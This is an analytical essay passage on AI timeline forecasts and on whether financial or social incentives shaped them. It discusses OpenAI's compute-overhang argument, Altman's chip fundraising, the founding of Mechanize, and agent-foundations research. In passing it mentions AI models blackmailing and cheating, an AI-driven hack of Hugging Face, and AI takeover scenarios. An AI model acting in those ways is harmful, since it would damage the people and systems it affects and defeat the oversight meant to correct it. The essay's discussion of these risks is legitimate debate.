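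Yudkowsky's record on timelines is harder to score than Cotra's, because he avoided giving a median. One commenter tried to infer it from his even-odds bet in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and from his remark in December 2022 that children conceived then might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. Both were partly jokes, but together they suggested a date between 2028 and 2030. The commenter thought he would prove more accurate than Cotra if AI capable of replacing humanity arrived before 2037, and less accurate otherwise. Karnofsky similarly complained that hardly anyone who disagreed with him at the time had stated a better forecast as specifically, though he named Kokotajlo as an exception.

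Yudkowsky said before ChatGPT's release that Cotra's timelines were too long, and she and Karnofsky have since moved towards his view. That counts in favour of his judgement of the report. But it is weak evidence about why Cotra chose her inputs, since people who reason fairly from thin evidence are often wrong by decades.

Even the size of the error is open to dispute. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the EA Forum discussion, pointed out that Cotra had defined transformative AI as software that could raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. At that rate the economy would double in about four years, and most economists doubted that even 6% was possible this century. An AI could do nearly all intellectual work as well as people and still not meet this definition if factories, laws and supply chains were slow to change. In December 2025, Barnett's median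 estimate for when AI would meet Cotra's definition was about 2045.

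## OpenAI's case for an early start and a slow takeoff

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, builds the technology whose arrival the other groups are trying to predict. In February 2023 it published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that the world would be safer if AGI came soon, because takeoff would then probably be slower. A year later, outsiders could check how seriously Altman took this argument against reports of his fundraising.

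Altman defined AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that it could come soon or far in the future, and that takeoff could be slow or fast, which makes four combinations. He said "many of us" at OpenAI thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest of the four. He explained only that choice, but his reasoning suggests how the others compare.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
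|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Little time before AGI, but years to study it and adapt | Little time before AGI or after it |
| **Long timeline** | Plenty of time before and after, but hard to get if computing power piles up | Plenty of time before AGI, then a sudden jump |

Altman wanted AGI soon because he thought developers would find it easier to coordinate and takeoff would probably be slower, since there would be less "compute overhang" (available computing power that AI developers aren't yet using). A slow takeoff would give people time to adapt and to solve safety problems by experiment.

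A long timeline with a slow takeoff looks even safer than a short one with a slow takeoff, since it offers as much time after AGI and more before it. The overhang doesn't change this comparison, because takeoff is slow in both cases, but it is a reason to think that people who wait for a long timeline with a slow takeoff will probably get a fast takeoff instead.

### How an overhang builds up

Suppose the computing power a leading lab can afford grows tenfold every three years, because chips keep getting cheaper. Suppose also that human-level AI, with the right method, would take all the computing power the lab can afford today.

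If researchers find the method today, the lab has barely enough computing power to build the AI. It has to wait three years for ten times as much and six years for a hundred times as much. So improvements that depend on more hardware arrive gradually, and researchers can study each model before they have the chips for the next.

If researchers find the method six years from now, the lab will already have a hundred times the computing power it needs to build human-level AI. Within months of building it, the lab can train a successor with a hundred times the computation. The extra computing power is the overhang, and all of it becomes usable as soon as researchers find the method.

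In both cases the more powerful AI arrives in about six years, but only an early start gives researchers human-level AI to experiment on throughout that time. Harbour, which learns by testing real models, would much prefer the early start. Cedar might get more from a late start, which would give it six quiet years to work on mathematics.

The danger of an overhang comes from holding back methods while the supply of chips keeps growing. If the AI labs and the chip factories all closed for six years and then reopened, takeoff would be later but no faster.

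### Building early as a safety measure

If the overhang argument is right, a company that pushes AI forward uses up the spare hardware before it becomes dangerous, while a cautious company that holds back lets it accumulate. OpenAI could therefore regard its main business as a contribution to safety.

The argument depends on how completely a lab could catch up after a delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two simple possibilities. A lab that stops doing larger training runs might later jump to where it would have been anyway, or it might resume its old rate of progress and stay behind. AI Impacts expects the lab to recover some of the lost progress but not all of it, because a run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the lab had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and because AI progress brings in the revenue, talent and research tools that produce more progress.

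Successful AI attracts investment in chips, but my six-year example assumes that chips improve at the same rate whether or not anyone builds AI. If an early start made computing power grow tenfold every 18 months instead of every three years, takeoff would still be slower than after a late start, but the more powerful AI would arrive after three years rather than six.

Forethought's reasons for expecting late AGI and slow takeoff to go together seem to contradict Altman, but both could be right. Forethought was asking what late AGI would show about how hard AI is to improve, while Altman was describing what would happen if people delayed AI they could have built sooner.

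Altman's point about coordination has some force too. The statement described it as lucky that AGI would probably need huge amounts of computing power, because everyone would then know who was building it. But a commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy thought that releasing ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made the race between companies much worse. The argument therefore holds only if companies use an early start to coordinate.

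The same reader wouldn't have been surprised to learn that the whole argument was a rationalisation of what Altman wanted to do anyway. Scott Alexander was suspicious of the whole statement. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on Astral Codex Ten, he compared it to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

The order of events gives some support to this suspicion. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company realised how much AI improved with scale. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned, believing this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence AGI's effect on the world. OpenAI was therefore committed to building large AI systems about six years before it published the overhang argument, though some of its staff may have believed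 the argument earlier.

Some evidence also favours OpenAI. The suspicious reader remembered taking the idea seriously years earlier, when someone who wasn't running an AI company asked whether short timelines might be better for coordination. People with nothing to gain could evidently find part of the argument persuasive. The statement also proposed measures that would constrain OpenAI, including outside audits and an agreement among leading developers to limit how fast they increased the computation used for new models.

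### Up to $7 trillion for chips

In February 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that this would enlarge the overhang Altman had warned about a year before. Cheaper and more plentiful chips would speed up AI, but people would not necessarily understand it any better.

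Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything like $7 trillion, but estimated that even 1% of it would nearly double annual spending on chipmaking equipment. He also noted that Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the board members who had voted to fire Altman in November 2023, had reviewed drafts of the statement. He had no evidence that the chip plans caused the firing, but thought they had probably added to the tension.

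An overhang is a mismatch between hardware and methods, so the world could shrink it either by improving the methods sooner or by making fewer chips. AI Impacts similarly argues that the overhang objection to slowing AI doesn't apply to policies that make computing power more expensive. OpenAI's original argument recommended only improving the methods sooner, which involved building AI. When Altman had a chance to affect the supply of chips, he reportedly tried to increase it.

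One of several replies from Altman's defenders was that "overhang" has more than one meaning. If it means idle chips, a larger supply doesn't create an overhang as long as AI companies use every chip as it leaves the factory. AI Impacts defines it more broadly, as how much more capable the top labs could make their AI in a short time if neither their own caution nor the law held them back. Chips already in use also count under that definition, because a lab that discovers a much better method can switch some of them from serving customers to training or running the new system.

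"Overhang" can also mean how much an AI could improve its own software on the hardware it already uses. An early start might make this overhang *larger*. The first AGI would run on crude methods and an enormous amount of hardware, and better methods could get much more out of the same machines.

A stronger reply is that steady investment makes progress smoother. New chip factories take years to build, so even trillions of dollars would increase the chip supply only gradually. If developers use each batch of chips immediately, they learn from the failures of one generation of AI before they have enough chips to build the next. Chips designed for today's AI may also be poorly suited to a radically different method, which would limit their usefulness after a sudden discovery.

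This reply is a reason to think a sudden jump is less likely, but a smooth takeoff can still be fast. In the invented example, doubling the growth rate of computing power cut the time between human-level AI and its more powerful successor from six years to three, even though no chips ever sat idle. Altman had said that a slow takeoff was valuable because it gave people time, and the chip plan still reduced that time.

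Someone could also argue that the factories would have been built anyway, perhaps by less careful people. If so, Altman's plan would have had little effect on takeoff speed or the supply of chips, but the second point would undermine the case for trying to raise $7 trillion.

### What OpenAI has built and argued since

OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the 2023 statement. According to Longterm Wiki's copy, titled *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the company added a note in October 2025 that the information about its corporate structure was out of date. The note didn't mention the rest. But OpenAI's leaders now give other reasons for wanting more computing power.

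In 2025, for example, Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of computing power might let AI find out how to cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wanted to choose between them. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* reports that he also expected more computing power to increase OpenAI's revenue. In *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the only responsible way to meet demand was to build more computing power, faster. That post uses the word "overhang" only for the productivity gap between people who use AI heavily and people who don't.

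OpenAI's plans have grown enormously, but not steadily. In January 2025 it committed to securing ten gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States by 2029. It passed that target by April 2026, having added more than three gigawatts in 90 days. In August 2025, Altman predicted that the company would spend trillions of dollars on data centres (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). By February 2026, however, OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing power by 2030, according to Futurism. That was less than half of its earlier $1.4 trillion commitment and less than a tenth of the $7 trillion in the *Wall Street Journal*'s report. In August 2026, *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) announced the first performance results for OpenAI's own chip, which is designed to run AI models.

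Events have partly supported the idea that early AI would use up spare hardware. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that ChatGPT arrived when there was a lot of untapped capacity, including factories that made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. AI companies have since used so much of it that rents for four-year-old chips are rising. But the world's AI computing capacity also grew about a thousandfold from the start of 2022, largely because of the demand that early AI created.

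A leading lab can have room to expand even during a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world has the equivalent of about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, most of which frontier labs don't use. A lab with a breakthrough and enough money could probably take over some of those chips. So there may be a large overhang by AI Impacts' definition, even though hardly any chips are idle.

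Altman himself said in a February 2026 interview that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought, and that he found this stressful. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* links the remark to OpenAI's use of AI to speed up its own research. An early start evidently hadn't produced as slow a takeoff as he expected. Takeoff might still be slower than it would have been after a late start, but nobody can observe that alternative.

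OpenAI's leaders then began to argue for slowing down. In June, Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026) called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary. In August, after an AI-driven hack of the company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused AI training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), an internal policy required the pause, and OpenAI had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. A month later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He thought the strongest reason to keep training smarter models quickly was defence against other people's AI, and he didn't mention overhang.

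By the reasoning of 2023, this combination is risky because the hardware available for the next big training run keeps growing if developers slow their runs while building data centres as fast as they can. A two-year pause might make a difference, though a two-week one makes almost none. The risk would be lower if developers ended a slowdown gradually, or limited their computing capacity as well as their training. OpenAI's leaders could argue this, but they don't discuss the problem in these statements.

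### Why the argument and the conduct differ

Disagreement between colleagues explains the apparent inconsistency in OpenAI's 2026 statements better than it explains the chip episode, in which Altman both wrote the statement and sought the money. His phrase "many of us" does leave open the possibility that he held the view only weakly. In 2026, on the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the company announced that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of their own. The Next Web noted the contrast in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

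Altman may also have changed his mind between February 2023 and February 2024, and Lovely invited him to say so. The Decoder reports that OpenAI later came to expect AGI to arrive through steady, incremental progress instead of a single breakthrough. Someone who believes this has less reason to fear that a discovery will suddenly put a stock of spare hardware to use. But Altman's later belief in a faster takeoff is a reason to worry *more* about the supply of chips, and OpenAI kept expanding that supply.

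Motivated reasoning would explain why Altman used the overhang argument when it favoured building AI and ignored it when it counted against building chips. Ordinary public relations, in which a company publishes a respectable argument it never relied on, would also explain this. The consistency test can't distinguish between these explanations here, because both would lead to the same conduct.

The episode is better evidence that the argument didn't guide OpenAI's decisions. Suppose a critic starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it did. The critic might put the chance that Altman would seek a vast increase in chip production at 15% if the argument guided OpenAI and 60% if it didn't, since an AI company has obvious commercial reasons to want more chips. Reports that Altman sought one would then lower the critic's probability that the argument guided OpenAI from 50% to 20%. These numbers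 are invented, and a critic who found the steady-investment reply convincing would choose a higher figure than 15%.

Internal records from 2023 and early 2024 could show whether Altman or his colleagues considered how the chip plan would affect takeoff speed. If they did and concluded that the plan was safe, they were at least taking their own argument seriously. If they never considered it, they probably hadn't relied on that argument when they decided to build AI early either.

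## From Epoch AI to Mechanize

Altman argued that building AGI early would be safer. Three forecasters who left the research institute Epoch AI to speed up AI had different reasons from his. They thought the benefits would be enormous and the dangers were exaggerated, and they expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to be a long way off.

Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch in 2022, and Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were researchers there. On 17 April 2025 the three announced Mechanize, a company meant to automate all work in the economy as soon as possible. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said the company would build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn, by trial and error, to finish long tasks, work with others and cope with interruptions. They pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year.

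### Why a late date makes the company easier to defend

In *You Better Mechanize*, the blogger thezvi thought the merits of the founders' plan depended largely on when superintelligence would arrive. If it is far off, automating ordinary jobs mostly makes people better off sooner, but if it is near, the work hastens its arrival and leaves less time to make it safe. Thezvi rejected the founders' forecast but could see why people who believed it would start such a company.

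Suppose Mechanize brings superintelligence forward by six months. People would lose 2.5% of their time to prepare if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived 20 years after the company's launch, and 17% if it would have arrived after three years.

Doubts about an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which each improved AI speeds up the research that produces the next, also make Mechanize's work easier to defend. If better software alone can drive the loop, the last missing ingredient may be an AI that can carry out long projects unaided, which Mechanize was trying to supply. If the loop also needs far more chips and data, AI could do office work for many years without setting off an explosion.

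The founders' forecast suited both the business and their defence of it. They thought AI's main value would come from doing ordinary labour, but that it couldn't yet do most of this work because it was unreliable and bad at carrying out plans. Mechanize would sell training meant to fix these weaknesses.

### Erdil's case for slow progress

Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch. In a 2025 essay for the institute, he gave a median estimate of about 20 years until the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that somebody could do from home. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 30%.

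He started with economic trends. People in such jobs earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so he took that as the revenue the AI industry would need to reach. He used Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, as a stand-in for the industry. If its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

But growth usually slows as an industry gets bigger. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled about ten times in the 1990s and, after inflation, at most twice more in the following decades. Erdil thought AI's growth rate might fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, that slowdown would extend the total from seven years to about 26.

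One reader objected that Nvidia's sales measure what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI does for them. The objection weakens the calculation but doesn't show whether the date should be earlier or later.

Erdil's second reason was that AI was bad at agency, which he described as making plans, adapting them and doing simple tasks competently. In a conversation recorded in early 2025, Erdil and Barnett discussed how AI had gone from very poor to world-class at competitive programming within five years. Yet Anthropic's model Claude needed about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, even though its training data included many guides to the game. Erdil also cited a test in which a model could pay $1 to open each of ten files and would win $3 for finding the one containing a password. The models started opening files, which a sensible player wouldn't do.

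He explained the contrast with *Moravec's paradox*, the observation that tasks that are easy for people are often hard for machines. Computers needed about a 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software to go from decent club chess player to world champion. Human brains don't differ nearly that much, so evolution can't have optimised them for chess. But almost everyone can assemble flat-pack furniture, which suggests that the skills involved were refined over a very long period of evolution and that machines will struggle to match them.

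His third reason was that AI research needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, as well as intelligence. Many of AI researchers' best ideas only work on very large models, and automated researchers in a data centre would soon run short of chips. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, progress in AI software would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. He still expected explosive growth eventually, once AI had automated much of the economy and could help build the chips and factories it needed. He admitted his arguments against a software explosion weren't very strong.

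Erdil had said there was no clear trend in agency to extrapolate, but METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can finish have since shown a steep one. Most of those tasks involve software, so he could still be right about messier jobs.

### What the founders believed, and when

The founders' estimates are unusually easy to date, which helps show whether they held their views before they had a company to defend. If they did, the company can't have caused those views.

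| Date of estimate | Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI that could do any remote job | About 2063 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | AI that could do any remote job | About 2055 |
| Early 2025 | Erdil | US growth above 5% a year | About 2055–2060 |
| Early 2025 | Barnett | US growth above 5% a year | About 2035–2040 |
| Early 2025 | Barnett | Growth above 30% a year | About 2045 or slightly later |
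| Spring 2025 | Erdil | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| April 2025 | Erdil and Besiroglu | AI remote worker that can do everything | 2040–2045 |
| December 2025 | Barnett | World growth of 20–30% a year | About 2045 |

The 2023 estimate comes from a discussion with Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, published about 17 months before Mechanize existed. Erdil's timeline was roughly three times as long as Cotra's and ten times as long as Kokotajlo's. Cotra worked for Open Philanthropy, which funded Epoch, so Erdil evidently wasn't copying a funder's view either.

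Barnett also voiced his doubts about the danger early. He says he had been criticising arguments for AI risk, and proposals to pause AI, since at least 2023. In 2024 he complained that MIRI's theories of doom appeared unfalsifiable. He and his co-founders later made the same charge in the title of an essay. He put the chance of doom this century below 20%, and said several people at MIRI put it at 80% or more.

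There is less evidence about Besiroglu. Tao Lin, whom thezvi quotes, had talked to all three founders over several years and said they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to speeding AI up.

The estimates from 2025 are less useful for this test. Barnett and Erdil may already have been planning the company when they recorded their conversation. Erdil's essay mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025, so the essay can't have appeared more than two weeks before the launch.

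Erdil did move one estimate between the conversation and the essay, bringing his date for automating remote work forward by about ten years. His estimate in the conversation was tentative ("maybe 30 years"), and he was already shortening his timelines because AI companies' revenue and AI's mathematical ability had grown faster than he expected. In 2023 he had thought leading labs might take ten years to reach annual revenues of $30–100 billion, but by early 2025 he expected this by 2028 or 2029. A critic could say that he had reason to expect automation sooner because he was now selling it, though an earlier date also made the company harder to defend to people who feared superintelligence.

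Barnett's estimate for very fast growth was about 2045 both shortly before the launch and eight months after it. The founders later told the *New York Times* that fully automating labour could take 10 to 30 years, according to *AI startup Mechanize aims to replace all professional roles*, a range wide enough to include both men's views.

### Can one motive explain two dates?

Erdil and Barnett had the same stake in Mechanize's success, but their median estimates of when US growth would exceed 5% were about 20 years apart. Barnett thought their views were probably at opposite ends of the range at Epoch. A critic could attribute Erdil's date to a wish to make the company look safe and Barnett's to a wish to impress investors, but choosing a different motive for each person could explain any pair of dates.

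The disagreement is evidence against the simplest accusation, that the founders picked a date to suit the company. It is weaker evidence against a subtler accusation, that they were biased in the beliefs they shared, and the defence of Mechanize depends more on those beliefs. A single motive could explain why they agreed that AI's main value lay in ordinary work, that a sudden software explosion was unlikely, and that the usual arguments for AI catastrophe were weak.

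Several years of working together could also explain why the three founders reached the same conclusions. They had the same data, argued with each other, and had chosen to work at an institute whose leaders, according to one observer, thought academics didn't take AI seriously enough and the safety community had poor models of it. People who reach the same conclusions in those conditions and then start a company based on them are a good example of self-selection. The early records support this explanation, although they can't show how each man first came to his beliefs.

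### The critics and Epoch's donors

Many people who worried about AI were angry. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought that automating the economy as fast as possible, without a plan to stop people gradually losing control of it, was as unwise as rushing to superintelligence.

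Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, welcomed the company at first because he preferred AI that did particular jobs to general superintelligence. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that this was one of the least specialised AI products he had heard a company pitch. An AI that can pursue long, vague goals and change its priorities when something goes wrong could do nearly anything. Ngo also expected autonomy to be the slowest part of AGI to arrive, so a company working on it would speed up the part that was holding back the rest.

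Erdil's own forecast strengthens this objection. If agency is the main obstacle, good training data for agency would speed up AI more than further progress in mathematics would. The founders could answer that one start-up won't make much difference to a problem that will take decades, but in that case it won't bring the benefits much sooner either.

Other critics asked what Epoch had led its donors to expect. In February 2023 the institute was raising money to last until September 2025, so it could still have been spending safety-minded donors' money after its staff changed their minds. One commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, compared this to a progressive campaign group that becomes moderate and keeps the donations. If donors wouldn't have paid for the new position, the group might owe them a refund.

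The comparison is imperfect because Epoch's donors got the research they paid for. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, said he had started the institute to gather evidence about AI and its risks, had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more, and had tried to be open about it. He pointed out that *AI 2027*, whose conclusions he rejected, relied heavily on Epoch's work. But three months before the launch, he had written that he took AI risks seriously and that they were worth preparing for. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the institute had clearly presented safety as a priority. Someone can take AI risks seriously and still want faster AI, but a donor might not have guessed that Sevilla wanted it.

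Epoch's grant applications would show whether it had promised more than research. If it had, donors would have a fair complaint even if Epoch made every forecast honestly. The funding also gave Mechanize's founders a financial reason to sound worried about AI while they worked at Epoch, but Barnett publicly argued the opposite.

### An accusation that fits both sides

In November 2025 the founders answered their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacked *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. The founders said the book offered parables instead of evidence, and that its examples of AI misbehaviour, such as blackmail and cheating, looked human rather than alien. They also argued that training shapes an AI's motives much more precisely than evolution shaped ours, because training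 can adjust every connection in the network, while evolution can only alter genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because nobody can safely test a method on an AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues replied that AI would pass through many intermediate stages, giving engineers time to find and fix faults, as they did with cars and planes. A fast takeoff may not leave enough time for this. A LessWrong reader objected that even in a slow takeoff there is a first time an AI is strong enough to win, however much engineers have practised on weaker models.

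When somebody copied *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* to the EA Forum in January 2026, most of the discussion was about money. Nick Laing found the arguments reasonable but couldn't trust them, because its authors' business was to accelerate AI. Yarrow Bouchard replied that the same logic applied to MIRI, which paid Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000. Bouchard argued that if they announced that the risk was tiny, donors would probably leave and both men would lose their jobs. Mechanize's founders, Bouchard added, could use their skills in safety work, while Yudkowsky and Soares had few other options.

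Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, disputed this. Kwa said that MIRI's salaries were ordinary for the industry, since a safety researcher at OpenAI could earn $310,000–460,000 plus about $500,000 in shares, and that Barnett would probably become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeded. Another commenter said that Soares had been a software engineer at Google and Microsoft and could easily go back to industry. David T thought both sides had a financial reason to believe that AI was extremely important, but saw a bigger difference between them and people who worked on malaria or factory farming, where strong opinions pay much less.

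The accusations fit both sides, so they are a reason to give less weight to what either says, but not to prefer one. Kwa's point about the size of the incentives could justify a slight preference. Suppose each side would certainly defend its position if it was right, but if it was wrong, Mechanize would still defend its position with a probability of 95%, and MIRI with a probability of 80%. Hearing both sides defend their positions then raises the probability that MIRI is right from 50% to only 54%. The numbers are invented, but a reader would probably learn more by checking whether training shapes an AI's motives as precisely as the essay claims than by comparing incentives. Bouchard complained that only one comment had discussed the essay's substance.

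Some replies did provide evidence about motive. On 1 February 2026, Barnett accepted that the charge was more plausible against him than against Yudkowsky, because he stood to gain far more. But he said he had formed his main views before he could profit much from them, and hadn't intended to start an AI company until just before Mechanize. He added that he could have kept quiet, or called his company a safety company. A commenter, Nick K., replied that these last two points only showed he wasn't lying, since people who deceive themselves will also make sacrifices for their beliefs.

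Yudkowsky answered with his own history. In 2001 his institute's main financial supporter was paying it to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and he told the supporter that they might need to work on making AI safe first. In the early 2020s he changed course again, from technical research to warning the public. He had also received a large gift of cryptocurrency from outside MIRI, partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Because his first change of course risked his funding, money is a poor explanation for his original concern about AI. Both men's replies rely on actions with known dates, which a critic could check without first deciding who is right about AI.

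Barnett thought people's social circles influenced their opinions far more than money did. If so, the commenters should have examined social ties rather than financial incentives on both sides. His point also applies to him, since his closest colleagues largely shared his doubts about AI catastrophe.

### Google and the money

The founders' financial stake soon became much larger. Mechanize raised $9.1 million in early 2026 at a $500 million valuation. By August, Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license its technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported in September that Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had joined Google DeepMind, and that Mechanize would continue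 under a new chief executive. This money can't have caused the opinions that Barnett and Erdil published in 2023, but the hope of it could have made those opinions harder to give up.

Google wanted help with coding, where its models lagged behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Mechanize had also begun with software engineering, though it still listed the automation of all valuable work as its long-term goal on its website. Coding is an odd place to start for founders who played down "geniuses in a data center", because it is one of the skills AI most needs to speed up AI research. Coding was simply a profitable first market if Erdil was right to give a software explosion only a 10% chance, but if he was wrong, Mechanize was helping to cause the explosion its founders doubted. Besiroglu now works for a company trying to build AGI, so the case for his work depends even more on Erdil's forecast.

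## Theoretical alignment research when timelines shorten

A late forecast for superintelligence makes it easier to defend both Mechanize and a very different group, the researchers who want a theory of AI's goals before anyone builds a dangerous system. These researchers work on *agent foundations*, the mathematical study of goals and rational choice, which is also the field of the fictional Cedar Institute. When forecasts of AGI moved closer, people in the field had to decide whether the work was still worth doing.

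Engineers who want an AI to keep the goals they gave it while it redesigns itself first need to know what it means for a program to have a goal. The usual mathematics of rational choice treats a decision-maker as separate from the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game. But an AI is part of the world. People can copy it or read its code, and it may build a successor smarter than itself. Agent foundations researchers look for definitions and theorems that still apply under these conditions.

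In *The Plan*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth aims to sort out confusions about agency and abstraction. An abstraction leaves out most details of a system and keeps the few that matter elsewhere. For example, an engineer can use a few numbers, such as a gas's temperature, to predict how it will push a piston, without tracking its molecules. Wentworth hopes that very different minds settle on the same abstractions, which would help people find recognisable concepts inside an AI. He can check his mathematics against ordinary physical systems, so he can learn whether it works before AGI exists.

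Theoretical alignment research is slow because nobody knows which definitions are right. Each insight tends to depend on earlier ones, so hiring more people helps only a little. New researchers also take a long time to train. Duleba (2026), in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform*, describes starting full-time alignment research with Wentworth that January. She already knew a lot of computer science, but she spent the first months mostly studying, and a few hours of Wentworth's explanations gave her about a week of material to work through. Even defenders of the field think that people working without AI would need decades to make some of this research practical.

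### Planning for AGI in 20 or 50 years

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks those decades may well be available. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), he gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and a further 40–45% chance over the 45 years after that, with a median of about 2075. He stressed that these were rough guesses. By AGI he meant AI that changes the world in the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out.

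Benson-Tilsen expects AGI to need several deep ideas about intelligence, comparable to the ideas of probability or universal computation. Few people have such ideas, and the ideas often have to come in sequence. The researcher Carl Shulman had argued that AGI was unusually likely soon because developers were increasing computing power so fast that they would quickly pass through most of the amounts AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen replied that this argument holds only if every necessary input is growing that fast, and that the supply of original thinkers about intelligence is not growing at that rate.

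Benson-Tilsen also thinks people misread language models. Someone who talks fluently about a branch of mathematics can usually recognise its structures in an unfamiliar setting and adapt them. A model's fluency is weaker evidence of this ability, because developers train models on short tasks that are easy to score and come with plenty of examples. When a model does something impressive, observers conclude that AI is more general than they thought, but he says they should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence.

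His case for neglected work doesn't depend on a median of 2075. Suppose ten funders have $10 million each, and all correctly put the chance of AGI within ten years at 70%. Each pays for the best project it knows of, which is one that produces results quickly. Together they spend $100 million on fast projects and nothing on slow ones. Suppose also that each doubling of spending does the same amount of good for either kind of project if its timeline comes true. The best split would then have been $70 million on fast projects and $30 million on slow ones. The funders' forecast was accurate, but they spent the money badly because none of them looked at total spending.

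Benson-Tilsen also thought that nobody would solve alignment within five years, so if AGI came that soon, everyone would die. He argued that people who couldn't help in that case should work on what would help in 20 or 50 years. He noted that this didn't make early AGI any less likely. Forethought estimates that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in two to ten years, and that direct work does best towards the early end of that range. That is a reason for alignment researchers to concentrate on early dates, though it hardly justifies ignoring later ones.

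A critic could still find a sign of motive in how Benson-Tilsen introduced a later debate. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (Benson-Tilsen and Demski, 2025) begins with his complaint that people trying to prevent catastrophe put too much effort into plans for AGI within ten years. "So I want to argue," he continues, that AGI isn't extremely likely to come that soon. Taken literally, this means he reached the strategic conclusion first and then looked for a forecast to support it. But he had published the same forecast and most of the same reasons two years earlier, and he may have joined the debate for a different reason than the one that led him to believe the forecast.

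Benson-Tilsen's agenda is no longer mainly agent foundations. In 2023 he named human intelligence enhancement as one of two key interventions beyond the standard ones, and in December 2025 he published a case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes human genetic engineering. Long timelines suit this work even better than they suit theory, since genetically enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up. His timeline estimate and the new agenda appear in the same 2023 post, so we can't tell from it which came first.

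### A theorist with short timelines

Abram Demski, who took the other side of the debate, also works on agent foundations. He initially put the chance of superintelligence by 2030 at roughly 50–60%, a timeline that suits his field badly.

Demski argued that AI companies change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that only imitates human writing will probably not do much better than the writers. In 2022 developers added training on which answers people preferred, so the limit became people's ability to judge an answer. In 2024 they added training on problems with answers that a computer can check, which could take AI well past human level on those problems. He also thought AI could speed up research without being very creative. If AI can implement in a few weeks a professor's idea that would take generations of graduate students 30 years, people can try every promising idea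 that nobody had time for.

Benson-Tilsen replied that more spare time doesn't produce proportionally more deep ideas, since most researchers never have one. He also saw little sign that the companies were looking for the right kind. He compared the forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses would soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people invented several other technologies. He put the chance that the companies' existing research would lead to AGI by 2030 below 4%.

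By the end, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. He thought that a 568-fold increase in training computation over five years, with no new ideas, would give at most a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2030. The companies had introduced a major new training method about once every two years. At that rate, there was time for only one or two more before AI research assistants would have to start producing the breakthroughs.

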